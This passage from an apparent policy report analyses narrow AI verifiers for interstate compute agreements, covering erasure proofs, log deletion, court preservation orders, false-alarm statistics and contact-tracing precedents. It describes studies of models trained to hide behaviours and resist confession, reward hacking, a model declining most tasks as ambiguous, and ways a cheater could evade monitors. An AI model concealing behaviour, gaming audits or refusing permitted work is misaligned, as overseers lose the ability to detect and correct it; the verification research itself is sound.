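Here L(*n*) is the number for location *n*, and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>k</sub> are the locations whose numbers feed into it. To recover a discarded number, the machine must work back through a long chain of hashes. If that takes at least γ hashes and the machine can compute at most *q* before the deadline, the test is sound when *q* < γ. Amodo's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, *q* is 40,900, and the engineers set γ at 65,536.

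The protection takes a lot of computing, because many of the numbers are too easy to recompute and are only steps toward the ones worth storing. In one calculation, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken about 61 hours, because it meant computing over 2,000 numbers for each one kept. Dividing the memory into small chunks and working on them in parallel made this far quicker. samdorey estimates from tests on H200 chips that filling the volatile memory in one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

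Disks take much longer to wipe. A 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help. Cankaya similarly estimates tens of minutes for the volatile memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. A and B could fit a day-long wipe between weekly checks, but a verifier with no disks would not need one.

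The machine has to fill all its memory and storage at the same time. If it wiped one disk and then the next, it could keep the records by moving them to whichever disk wasn't being wiped. It also has to be cut off from other computers that could hold the records or answer the challenges for it. The challenger needs to know how much memory the machine has, because the test would miss a hidden chip. Cankaya doesn't settle how much data a cheater could hide in the spare capacity of flash drives, which ordinary commands can't erase.

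Some memory can't be wiped because it has to hold the operating system and drivers while the wipe runs. On a small Raspberry Pi computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes, plus an attached drive. For large systems, samdorey expects the part that can't be wiped to be less than one gibibyte. That is too little to hold the weights of a large model, but enough for every encryption key in A's logs and several hundred thousand pages of text.

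Random challenges are likewise better at detecting large amounts of secretly kept data than small amounts. Suppose B's machine has 15 terabytes of storage and secretly keeps 2 terabytes of A's model weights. The chance that 100 challenges all fail to detect this is less than one in a million. If the machine keeps only one gigabyte, 100 challenges have a less than 1 per cent chance of detecting it, and A would need about 45,000 challenges for a 95 per cent chance.

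For small secrets, then, A has to rely on physical control. It could insist that the machine never leave the room, and that both sides watch someone shred it when it is retired. B will object, for the same reason that warhead inspectors want to take their equipment home and open it up.

None of these methods works on copies that the machine sent elsewhere before the wipe. A full set of random numbers shows only that the records are no longer in that memory. Keeping copies from leaving the room depends on the output filter, the room's isolation and its guards.

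### Why forgetting makes people more open

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) use an economic model in *NDAI* to show why reliable deletion matters before anyone hands over data. An inventor wants to sell an idea, but the buyer won't pay before seeing it and no longer needs to pay afterwards. Stephenson and colleagues cite research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never form because founders fear imitation.

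In the model, the idea is worth ω if the buyer invests and a smaller amount, α<sub>0</sub>ω, if the inventor develops it alone. Suppose these are $80 million and $40 million, so α<sub>0</sub> is 0.5. Because the buyer can take, without paying, whatever the inventor reveals, the inventor reveals nothing and makes $40 million, and the buyer makes nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues then let each side send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, the enclave deletes the whole session. The buyer can no longer gain by looking and then refusing to pay, so the inventor can safely reveal everything. Under the model's bargaining rule, the price is (1 + α<sub>0</sub>)/2 of the value, or $60 million here, which leaves the buyer with $20 million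 and makes both sides better off.

Real enclaves can fail, so the model also limits how valuable a secret they can protect. The parties split the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that a thief needs *k* of them to work together. If each provider that cheats has a chance *p* of being caught, and discovery costs the thieves a penalty C, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

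Φ = *k*C × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one enclave can protect a secret worth up to $2.5 million, and three can protect one worth up to about $29 million. An inventor whose idea is worth more than this limit, Φ, reveals only part of it, up to Φ.

A checked party faces a similar choice when it negotiates what a verifier may read. A company can offer its whole codebase if it expects the files to be deleted after an hour, but will offer a summary if it expects an auditor to keep them for years. The model is less encouraging for A and B because it relies on the enclave providers fearing a penalty, and a provider that stole A's secrets on the orders of B's government might get a reward. Φ could then be close to zero, and A would still withhold anything it could not risk losing.

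### The records that accountability needs

Suppose an engineer discovers in June that the verifier's model has been overlooking weights in a certain file format. If all the data from the January to May checks has been deleted, nobody can find out whether A exploited the mistake. A state that had deceived the verifier once could never be caught for it, so the prospect of later checks with better software would not deter cheating. Deletion can also hurt an honest state. To appeal against a false alarm, A has to show what the job did, and anyone who suspects that the verifier is faulty needs the original inputs to repeat the check.

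The smallest useful record is a list of hash commitments, or fingerprints. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints of 3,000 jobs a week take up 96 kilobytes. They can't restore a lost file, but they can confirm that a file someone produces later matches the original. A fingerprint can still reveal a short or predictable record. If B knows that an entry names one of 1,000 customers, it can fingerprint all 1,000 names and look for the match. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it.

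Fingerprints are useful only while someone has the original records. In Cankaya's design, the checked party, A, stores the records or keeps what it needs to recreate them exactly. If A can't produce a record that B asks for, or the record doesn't match its fingerprint, A fails the challenge outright. Without that rule, A could withhold any incriminating record and blame a disk failure.

However, the rule also penalizes honest accidents. If A lost one record in 10,000, about a quarter of its weekly samples would include a missing record. A would need to keep good backups for as long as B could ask questions. The agreement should therefore let A destroy its records after a set period, perhaps two years.

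The auditor-in-a-box proposal keeps the full records but encrypts them with a key that only the enclave holds. Its designers had in mind AI companies whose customers want their conversations deleted immediately. A company that deletes them can examine only one request at a time, so it will miss a series of innocent-looking requests that add up to something dangerous. Under the proposal, the company can store the conversations for months, but can read them only by running a program that both sides have signed. The designers acknowledge that this is no longer zero retention, because the logs exist and could leak.

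Destroying the enclave's key on shutdown would make the encrypted logs permanently unreadable, so the key has to be kept, which gives a thief much longer to steal it. The thief would also get more data, because a successful attack on a stateless verifier exposes the week's 3,000 jobs, while an encrypted archive would hold 468,000 after three years. Any new program that the two sides signed could also read the whole archive.

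A and B would do better if B kept the fingerprints, A kept the originals, and nothing stayed in the sealed room. Encrypted logs make more sense between a company and its customers, because a customer planning an attack would get rid of the originals, and the company has no treaty under which to punish that.

### When a court forbids deletion

Deletion can also fail because someone outside the agreement stops it. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, in a copyright case that *The New York Times* had started in late 2023. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that this was destroying evidence.

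In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers asked again, and OpenAI still did not say whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

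OpenAI (2025) replied the next day that the order made it disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses and governments. Wang declined to reconsider, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright.

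The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions. The court clarified on 27 May that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI counted the version for universities as exempt too. Developers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the replies.

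OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on 9 October, still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to preserve future logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could therefore remain stored after the duty to keep new data ended. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and that it was not giving the data to the publishers at that time.

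Later in the case, Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search its logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, much as a narrow verifier would. Wang instead ordered the company to produce 20 million chat logs, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). This is one side's accusation, but any company that deletes records while being sued can expect to face the same one.

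The table applies an order like the one of May 2025 to four ways of running a verifier.

| Design | What the order could preserve | What it would take to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept | Nothing, since no stored record exists | – |
| Hash commitments only | The fingerprints | The originals, from whoever has them |
| Plaintext with the checked party | All the records | A second order to the checked party |
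| Encrypted logs | The scrambled records | A new program with both parties' signatures, or a break-in |

Only the first design, which resembles the zero-data-retention service, was completely beyond the court's reach. Enterprise customers got the same protection in practice, but only because of a court's decision, and another court might decide differently. Encrypted logs would have given partial protection. The second signature helps most when the two parties are in different countries, because a court with authority over both could order both to sign.

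A court might also go further than Wang did and order a company to start recording data that its system never stored. Attestation would make this hard to do secretly, because the checked party could see that the program had changed before sending it any data. It would not protect data already in an archive.

No court has authority over both A and B, but each state's government can overrule its own engineers. B's parliament could pass a law requiring B's machine to keep what it reads. If the machine then kept anything large, it would fail the next erasure test, and A could stop supplying records until the two governments settled the matter.

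## How much usefulness the limits cost

A verifier that answers fixed questions in one word and keeps nothing afterwards is less useful to its owners than a human inspector could be. Restricting it to short answers barely reduces its usefulness if it makes no mistakes, but reduces it a lot if it makes even a few.

### What a one-word answer can still detect

If a share *p* of state A's jobs break the rule, the probability that a random sample of *n* jobs contains no violations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A weekly check of 3,000 jobs therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation when one job in 1,000 breaks the rule. This chance does not depend on the length of the verifier's answer, so a verifier that wrote state B ten pages about each job would catch A no more often than one that released a single word.

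The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Cankaya's online draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. Checking about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million, and finding no violations is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rule.

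| Jobs checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

These odds assume that cheating requires many forbidden jobs. If A hid one enormous training run among a million small jobs, a sample of 3,000 would include it only 0.3 per cent of the time. A and B can fix this by splitting long jobs into records of equal size, such as one hour on one chip. If the run used 1 per cent of all chip-hours, the sample would then contain about 30 records from it.

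### The price of small errors

Large samples also give the verifier many chances to be wrong. If it checks 3,000 jobs a week and one flag is enough for "not compliant", an error rate of 0.1 per cent per job fails an honest state in 95 per cent of weeks. To expect only one false flag in ten years (520 weeks), the states would need an error rate of 1 in 1.56 million jobs. A comparison of fingerprints can meet that standard, but a language model that has to decide whether a script secretly trains a model probably can't.

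A and B could instead require several flags. When many jobs each have a small chance of producing a flag, the number of flags follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k* flags) = e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

Here λ is the average number of flags. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an honest state averages 3 flags a week. A state that also breaks the rule in 0.1 per cent of its jobs averages 6, if the verifier flags every real violation. If the filter releases "not compliant" only after eight flags in a week, it does so in about 1.2 per cent of weeks for the honest state and only about 26 per cent for the cheating state.

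The states could recover most of the lost detection by waiting longer for each result. If they ran one check of 30,000 jobs every ten weeks, the honest state would average 30 flags and the cheating state 60.

| Rule for "not compliant" | An honest state fails | A state that cheats in 0.1% of jobs fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 flag in 3,000 jobs, weekly | 95% of checks | 99.8% of checks |
| 8 flags in 3,000 jobs, weekly | 1.2% of checks | 26% of checks |
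| 45 flags in 30,000 jobs, every ten weeks | 0.6% of checks | 98% of checks |

The longer check still releases one word, and the verifier doesn't have to store anything between checks, because A keeps the original records until the sample is drawn. However, a violation could go on for more than two months before B hears of it. That delay may be acceptable for a slow build-up of forbidden work, but not for a training run that finishes in six weeks.

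The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often won't be. If A runs the same weather simulation 500 times a week and the model misreads it, the flags will come in clusters. Counting each distinct program only once would help.

Requiring a second language model to agree would remove less than half of the false flags if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models. If each model wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest jobs, both would wrongly flag about 0.056 per cent. An honest state would still fail about 81 per cent of its weeks under a one-flag rule that counts only flags that both models raise.

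### Why "not compliant" settles so little

Suppose B believes there is a 1 per cent chance that A is cheating, and the verifier then answers "not compliant". Under the one-flag rule, B should raise that chance only to 1.05 per cent, because honest states fail that rule almost as often as cheats do. The chance rises to about 18 per cent under the eight-flag rule and about 61 per cent under the ten-week rule. Even with the best of the three rules, B is left with a serious doubt that it cannot resolve from the answer alone.

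A failed check may come from an attempt to cheat, a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case, and the result looks the same each time. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If B treats every failure as a malfunction, A has little to fear from cheating, but if B treats them all as violations, the agreement will soon break down. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what can happen when governments escalate on ambiguous technical evidence.

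A verifier could avoid much of this by giving its reasons. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task and returns a certificate with its evidence instead of only a score. In tests on 445 records of agents' work, it was more accurate than the best system that only gave a score. In one case, the official benchmark had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task. The certificate included a test that anyone could run to see the program fail.

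B can't receive such a certificate, because a program that demonstrates the violation would contain A's code. The certificate could go to A alone, which already owns the records, so nobody new would learn A's secrets. An honest state could use it to find out quickly what went wrong, but a dishonest one could use it to improve its disguises. A and B might therefore agree to release the certificate only once A can no longer change the records, and to withhold the parts that describe how the model spotted the problem.

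### Long reasoning behind a short answer

People sometimes take the poor early results of yes-or-no models as evidence that short answers make a model less accurate. One such result comes from a test on coloured networks that Shumailov and colleagues published in January 2025. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to answer YES if no two connected points shared a colour. Its YES answers were right 83 per cent of the time, but it answered YES for only 14 per cent of the correctly coloured networks. If YES had meant "compliant", the model would have wrongly flagged 86 per cent of the compliant cases. Its overall accuracy was 35 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about 73 per cent of the networks were correctly coloured, so a program that always answered YES would have been right about twice as often.

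The test shows little about the effect of short answers themselves, because the prompt also told the model to produce nothing but YES or NO and not to write code. The model had no room to work through the connections one by one. The prompt numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but included a colour 0 in its example, so a model that took the numbering literally might have rejected correct colourings. A verifier with a fixed question would repeat such a mistake in every check until both states signed a correction.

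A and B's filter acts only after the model has finished reasoning, so the model can reason at any length before it releases one word. The auditor in Agentic Witnessing worked this way and still found code that was missing from published projects.

Taking away the model's tools may reduce its usefulness more than shortening its answer does. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial relationship in some of the networks and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. Without tools, the model did well on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457, even though single attempts took 23 to 62 minutes. With a calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks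 without a planted relationship, though the scoring covered only the places where one might have been. The model did just as well when the calculator gave it only the network's predictions as when it could also read the weights.

This matters for a verifier without power to act, because a ban on running code could easily cover calculators too. The calculator in the experiment accepted only the model's own arithmetic. It could not load other software or open files, and it restarted for each calculation and stopped after 60 seconds. A and B could allow a tool like this without running any program that A wrote.

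The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. Under a one-sentence instruction, the model declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a distortion, saying the question had no unique answer. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, and it declined none of 24 tasks. A treaty verifier with the first instruction would answer "cannot tell" most of the time. With the longer instruction, it would settle disputed meanings itself, so A and B would do better to settle them in their worked examples.

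Hausenloy and Li have built an inspector that gives answers longer than one word but shorter than an essay. According to Cankaya, it consists of Anthropic's Claude with some supporting software. It reads measurements of an AI chip's power, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature, and returns a verdict, its confidence in that verdict and the signals that led to it. In a demonstration, it judged whether a chip was training a model or running one, and how large the model was.

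The inspector reads no code and no customer text, so even a complete leak of its input would reveal less than a leak of A's logs. Its answer could also fit in less than 13 bits, because a form with one of two verdicts, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a tick beside any of the five signals has 6,464 possible versions. B would learn which physical measurements looked odd but nothing about what the job was for. Cankaya lists the precision of such inspectors and their resistance to deliberate deception as open questions, so the demonstration mainly supports the format.

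### How much auditors gain from more access

The least restrictive alternative to a narrow verifier is to let inspectors see almost everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving them read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and company communications. AI agents would search these for possible violations, and inspectors on site could question employees and examine equipment by hand.

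Inspectors like these could find things that A and B's verifier never will. For example, they might read an employee's message that mentions a data centre A has not declared, whereas the verifier reads only the logs of declared ones. Such wide access may be reasonable for a company under domestic regulation, but it would expose the secrets that rival states wanted a machine to protect.

Experiments suggest that extra access does not always help AI auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

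The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then ran them all and collected the replies, which raised success to between 52 and 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but worked slightly less well than conversation on the models most effectively trained against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut success to 22.3 per cent because it led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

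The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. They also mention cases where access clearly mattered, including an earlier exercise in which teams that could only prompt the models and read their replies failed to tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

An investigator can easily check a suspicion against evidence, but coming up with the right suspicion is hard. When a verifier's questions are fixed, the negotiators do the hard part beforehand. If they miss the right question, the verifier is less useful than an investigator would be, because it won't come up with that question itself.

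More material can also make a report look better than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), AI auditors cited about ten items per report when they had evidence about a model's internal workings, and about four when they had only evidence about its outward behaviour. But when the experimenters shuffled the internal evidence so that it came from other cases, the auditors still cited 9.65 items per report. If B received long explanations full of references, it would have to check the references before trusting them, and it would need A's records to do that.

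*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from giving auditors more resources. Adding a codebase could make them worse at drawing out reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the measure of its success. The results also depended heavily on which model did the auditing. GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 gave very different figures for how often a DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. If A and B replaced their verifier's model halfway through the year, the number of flags could jump even if neither state changed its behaviour.

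A newer study more directly examines the effect of shortening an auditor's findings. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records of real stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. One kind of flaw reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that a dangerous symptom lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra, with access only to the models' predictions, audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. All three misses involved the smallest of the reversals.

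The auditor also listed too many other problems. The audits produced 1,089 reports that a program could check, and 60 per cent of them failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models.

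If the auditor had answered only "problem" or "no problem", it would have flagged 21 of 24 clean cases. But it put the planted flaw first on its list in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. A program that tested only the first item on each list, and released "problem" when that item passed the test, would have caught at least those 68 and flagged 6 clean cases, with an answer still one bit long. A and B could use the same arrangement, with the language model proposing its strongest suspicion and ordinary software testing it before the filter counts a flag.

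An ordinary program written for this purpose found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the test. Its programmers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and built it to use the same measures as the test. The prompt also described the three kinds to the language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would detect a kind of flaw that wasn't specified in advance.

Short answers can also mean that an auditor has to ask more questions. *Sequential fairness auditing with limited output access* (2026) compared auditors who see only a model's decisions with auditors who also see the scores behind them. For some measures of fairness, seeing the scores greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped little when the model was close to the line between fair and unfair. A and B can expect the same, since explanations will help least with the borderline jobs that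 cause most arguments.

### Appeals and disclosure in stages

A verifier can be silent about most jobs and still reveal more about the few that cause a dispute. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it. For A and B, the escalating levels of disclosure that Cankaya proposes might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What B learns | Who starts it |
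|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly answer | The filter releases one of three answers. | At most 1.6 bits | The timetable |
| Appeal | A sends further evidence into the sealed room, and the verifier looks again. | Whether the answer has changed | A |
| Identification | The filter releases the fingerprint of each flagged job. | At most 11.6 bits per job | B, if the appeal fails |
| Reason | The filter releases one of eight agreed reasons. | At most 3 bits per job | B, if A cannot explain the job |
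| Reading | Inspectors read the job's code in the sealed room. | "Violation", "error" or "unresolved" | A joint commission |

The appeals process for the auditor in a box is based on the idea that if a flag is wrong, some fact must exist that would show it. The accused party, which has the strongest reason to find that fact, can add context to the record or propose another question whose answer would clear it. The box evaluates either one with prompts that both sides have signed, so nobody else sees the evidence. Because honest parties can clear themselves, the designers prefer a sensitive verifier that raises too many alarms to one that misses violations.

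Appeals work well when the verifier flags a job because a file is missing, since A can supply the file. They work less well when A has to prove a negative, such as that a table of rainfall data contains no hidden weights. A could also invent evidence, so the verifier should accept only files that A fingerprinted before the check. A dishonest party might also submit one altered version after another until something passes. To discourage this, the designers keep a permanent public list of all appeals, including failed ones. A list full of rejected attempts would look suspicious, but it would also give B more information than the weekly answer does.

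In the last stage, people have to decide any cases the machine could not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar step for software that classifies the activity of AI chips. When a chip's activity matches no approved pattern, inspectors would review the code to see whether someone has broken the treaty or the classifier needs an update.

A would hardly let B's own experts read its code every time the verifier made a mistake, so the choice of inspectors matters a lot. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, covers inspections under existing agreements. Most commonly, states inspect each other, but they can also create a new organisation by treaty or delegate the work to an existing one. The paper suggests combining these arrangements in layers for an AI treaty. Inspectors from a third country or an international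 body would be easier for A to accept, but they could still remember what they read, which is the problem that AI verifiers were supposed to solve.

Staged disclosure can bring back every form of creep that the limits were meant to stop. Giving reasons makes answers more detailed, involving inspectors adds users, and the room has to keep a disputed job until someone rules on it. An appeal can add a question, and if a finding leads to a classifier update, the update changes what the classifier will flag in future.

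The number of honest jobs that inspectors read depends mostly on the verifier's error rate. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest jobs and inspectors read every flagged job, they will read about 156 honest jobs a year from each state. If they read flagged jobs only in weeks with at least eight flags, the number falls to about five. A and B can limit the exposure further by letting inspectors see only the disputed job, deleting it once they have ruled, and counting every identification and reason toward the yearly limit on leaked bits.

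### Cheats among the false alarms

Readers of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* raised a harder objection. Cankaya's argument that a single catch is enough to deter a secret cheat works only if a flag means cheating. One reader expected AI inspectors to raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the other side to ignore the real ones. Another complained that Cankaya had not answered this, and thought a cheat could stay within the normal level of noise without having to avoid the samples.

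The numbers support the objection. If A breaks the rule in only one job in 5,000, it will average 3.6 flags a week instead of 3 and reach eight flags in about 3 per cent of weeks, compared with 1.2 per cent for an honest state. Adding up a year's flags helps only if B knows the honest rate precisely, since 187 flags might come from this much cheating or from a verifier that is slightly worse than its makers thought. A can also make the honest rate look higher by running many innocent jobs that resemble violations.

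Another reader's partial reply was that an early, coarse check doesn't have to prove anything, because it only decides where to look more closely. If a chip's activity might be training, the next step would be to inspect it rather than accuse anyone. The critic had already argued that the rate of false alarms limits what any such procedure can establish, whoever runs it. That seems too strong, because an inspector who reads the code has evidence that the first check lacked. But false alarms do limit how many flags people will have the patience to investigate.

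A and B can use random sampling a second time to make it harder for A to keep hiding violations among false alarms. Each week, the inspectors could choose one flagged job at random and examine it thoroughly, even if the week's total was too low for a "not compliant". In the example, one flag in six is real, so the inspectors would pick a real one in about 16 per cent of weeks. If they recognise every violation they read, they would have an 83 per cent chance of finding one within ten weeks. However, a third country's inspectors would read up to 52 of A's jobs every year, even if A was completely honest.

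### What each limit costs

Requiring inspectable, repeatable code burdens the data centre rather than the verifier. A reader of Cankaya's draft warned that rerunning jobs exactly would force the data centre's owner to freeze all its software or retest it after every update, and that serious work would move to unmonitored computers. Cankaya replied that widely used software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them, because each training step depends on the one before.

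| Limit | What it costs | When the cost matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The verifier misses violations that nobody thought to ask about. | The rule states a broad goal, or technology changes faster than the parties can agree on new questions. |
| Answers of a few bits | B cannot tell a mistake from cheating without a further procedure. | The verifier has to interpret code. The cost is very small when it only compares fingerprints. |
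| No power to act | The verifier cannot fetch missing evidence or stop a violation. | The evidence lies outside the job's folder, or the forbidden work finishes within days. |
| Deletion after each check | The verifier cannot notice patterns across checks, and lost records may protect a past cheat. | A state cheats slowly, or someone discovers a fault in the verifier months later. |
| Code that every party can inspect | The parties may have to use an open model that a cheat can practise against, and software that changes slowly. | A state has the staff to search for disguises, or the rule covers training as well as the running of models. |

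## What happened to other single-purpose systems

Each of these drawbacks gives someone a reason to ask for looser limits later. Advocates of narrow verifiers reply that a system built for one purpose is hard to use for another. People hoped the same of contact-tracing apps, a photo scanner, a fingerprint database and drug-sniffing dogs, and enough time has passed to see whether they were right.

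Most of these systems had both technical limits, which people could get past only by rebuilding the system, and rules, which they could change just by deciding to.

### Contact tracing with and without names

In April 2020, Google and Apple announced a way for phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), each phone broadcasts a random number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and replaces it every 10 to 20 minutes. Each phone records the numbers it receives from nearby phones. A user who tests positive can agree to publish the keys that generated their phone's recent numbers. Every other phone downloads the published keys at least once a day, checks them against the numbers it has recorded and warns its owner if it finds a match.

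A health authority that used the system received the published keys. When a user got a warning, the authority could also learn the day and length of the contact, the signal strength and the type of report, but not who had met whom. This limit was technical, because matching took place on phones and no server held a list of meetings that a government could demand. The ban on location data was contractual, and an app could use the system only if its developer agreed not to ask phones for their location.

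Health officials wanted that location data. Michigan Public's *Apple, Google Coronavirus Tool Won't Track Your Location. That Worries Some States* (2020) reports that more than 30,000 people in North Dakota had already downloaded an app that tracked them by GPS. Vern Dosch, who led the state's contact tracing, wanted to know if several infected people had been to the same bar or shop. To use Apple and Google's system, the state would have to build a second app without location data, and Dosch doubted that many residents would want both.

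Health departments also found it hard to run coronavirus-tracking apps without Apple and Google. According to motoring.co.za's *Apple, Google build coronavirus-tracking system* (2020), a reprint of a Washington Post report, Apple stopped other developers' apps from tracking Bluetooth in the background, so a health department's own app worked only while it was open on the screen. Officials in Alberta pleaded with Apple for help but got none. Matt Stoller, of a think tank that opposes monopolies, complained that a "private government" was making choices that belonged to elected governments. By June 2021, 26 of 56 US states and territories (counting the District of Columbia) had an app, all using the Apple-Google system, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

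The National Health Service (NHS) in England and Wales first wanted a central database for its contact-tracing app, but the app kept becoming inactive on people's phones, so the NHS switched to the Apple-Google system. In April 2021 it tried to release an update that would have encouraged infected users to upload a list of venues they had visited. Meyer (2021) reports in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* that the companies blocked it. The companies could keep their own system narrow, but they could not control what else a government built. Scotland had been collecting such lists since December through a separate check-in app, which the companies' terms did not cover.

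The narrow app still seems to have been useful. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimate that its contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Their range is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million cases, partly because they had only anonymous totals and could not tell, for instance, how many people received both an app warning and a call from a human contact tracer.

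Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how the companies later gave health authorities more information while hiding individual records. If its owner has agreed, a phone turns data such as whether it has shown a warning into zeros and ones. It flips each bit with a small probability, then splits it into two random-looking numbers. For example, a phone could represent a 1 by sending 700 to the health authority's server and 310 to a server run by another organisation. The two add up to 1,010, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,009, but neither number reveals anything alone. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones, and the authority combines the two sums to get the total.

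The probability of a flip is 1/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1), where a smaller ε means more privacy. The companies set ε at 8, so a phone flips only about one bit in 3,000. Most of the protection therefore comes from the two servers keeping their shares apart. If the organisations running them colluded, they would see the reports almost unaltered, but without the senders' addresses.

This change let the system answer more questions, with users' consent and without exposing anybody's contacts. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, writes that engineers at ISRG, the nonprofit that helped build the analytics system, were using what they had learned to develop a general-purpose measurement service for any organisation. Google and Apple shut down the exposure notification system itself on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*. They had promised in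 2020 to switch it off once it was no longer needed.

Singapore's TraceTogether also used Bluetooth, through an app or a small token that people could carry. It had several of the limits that a narrow verifier needs. Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, told Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that TraceTogether collected no location data, kept encrypted records on the user's device and deleted them after 25 days. The government had also published the code. But the TraceTogether server held each user's registration details, including a phone number or national identity number, and could use them to identify the people in a device's records.

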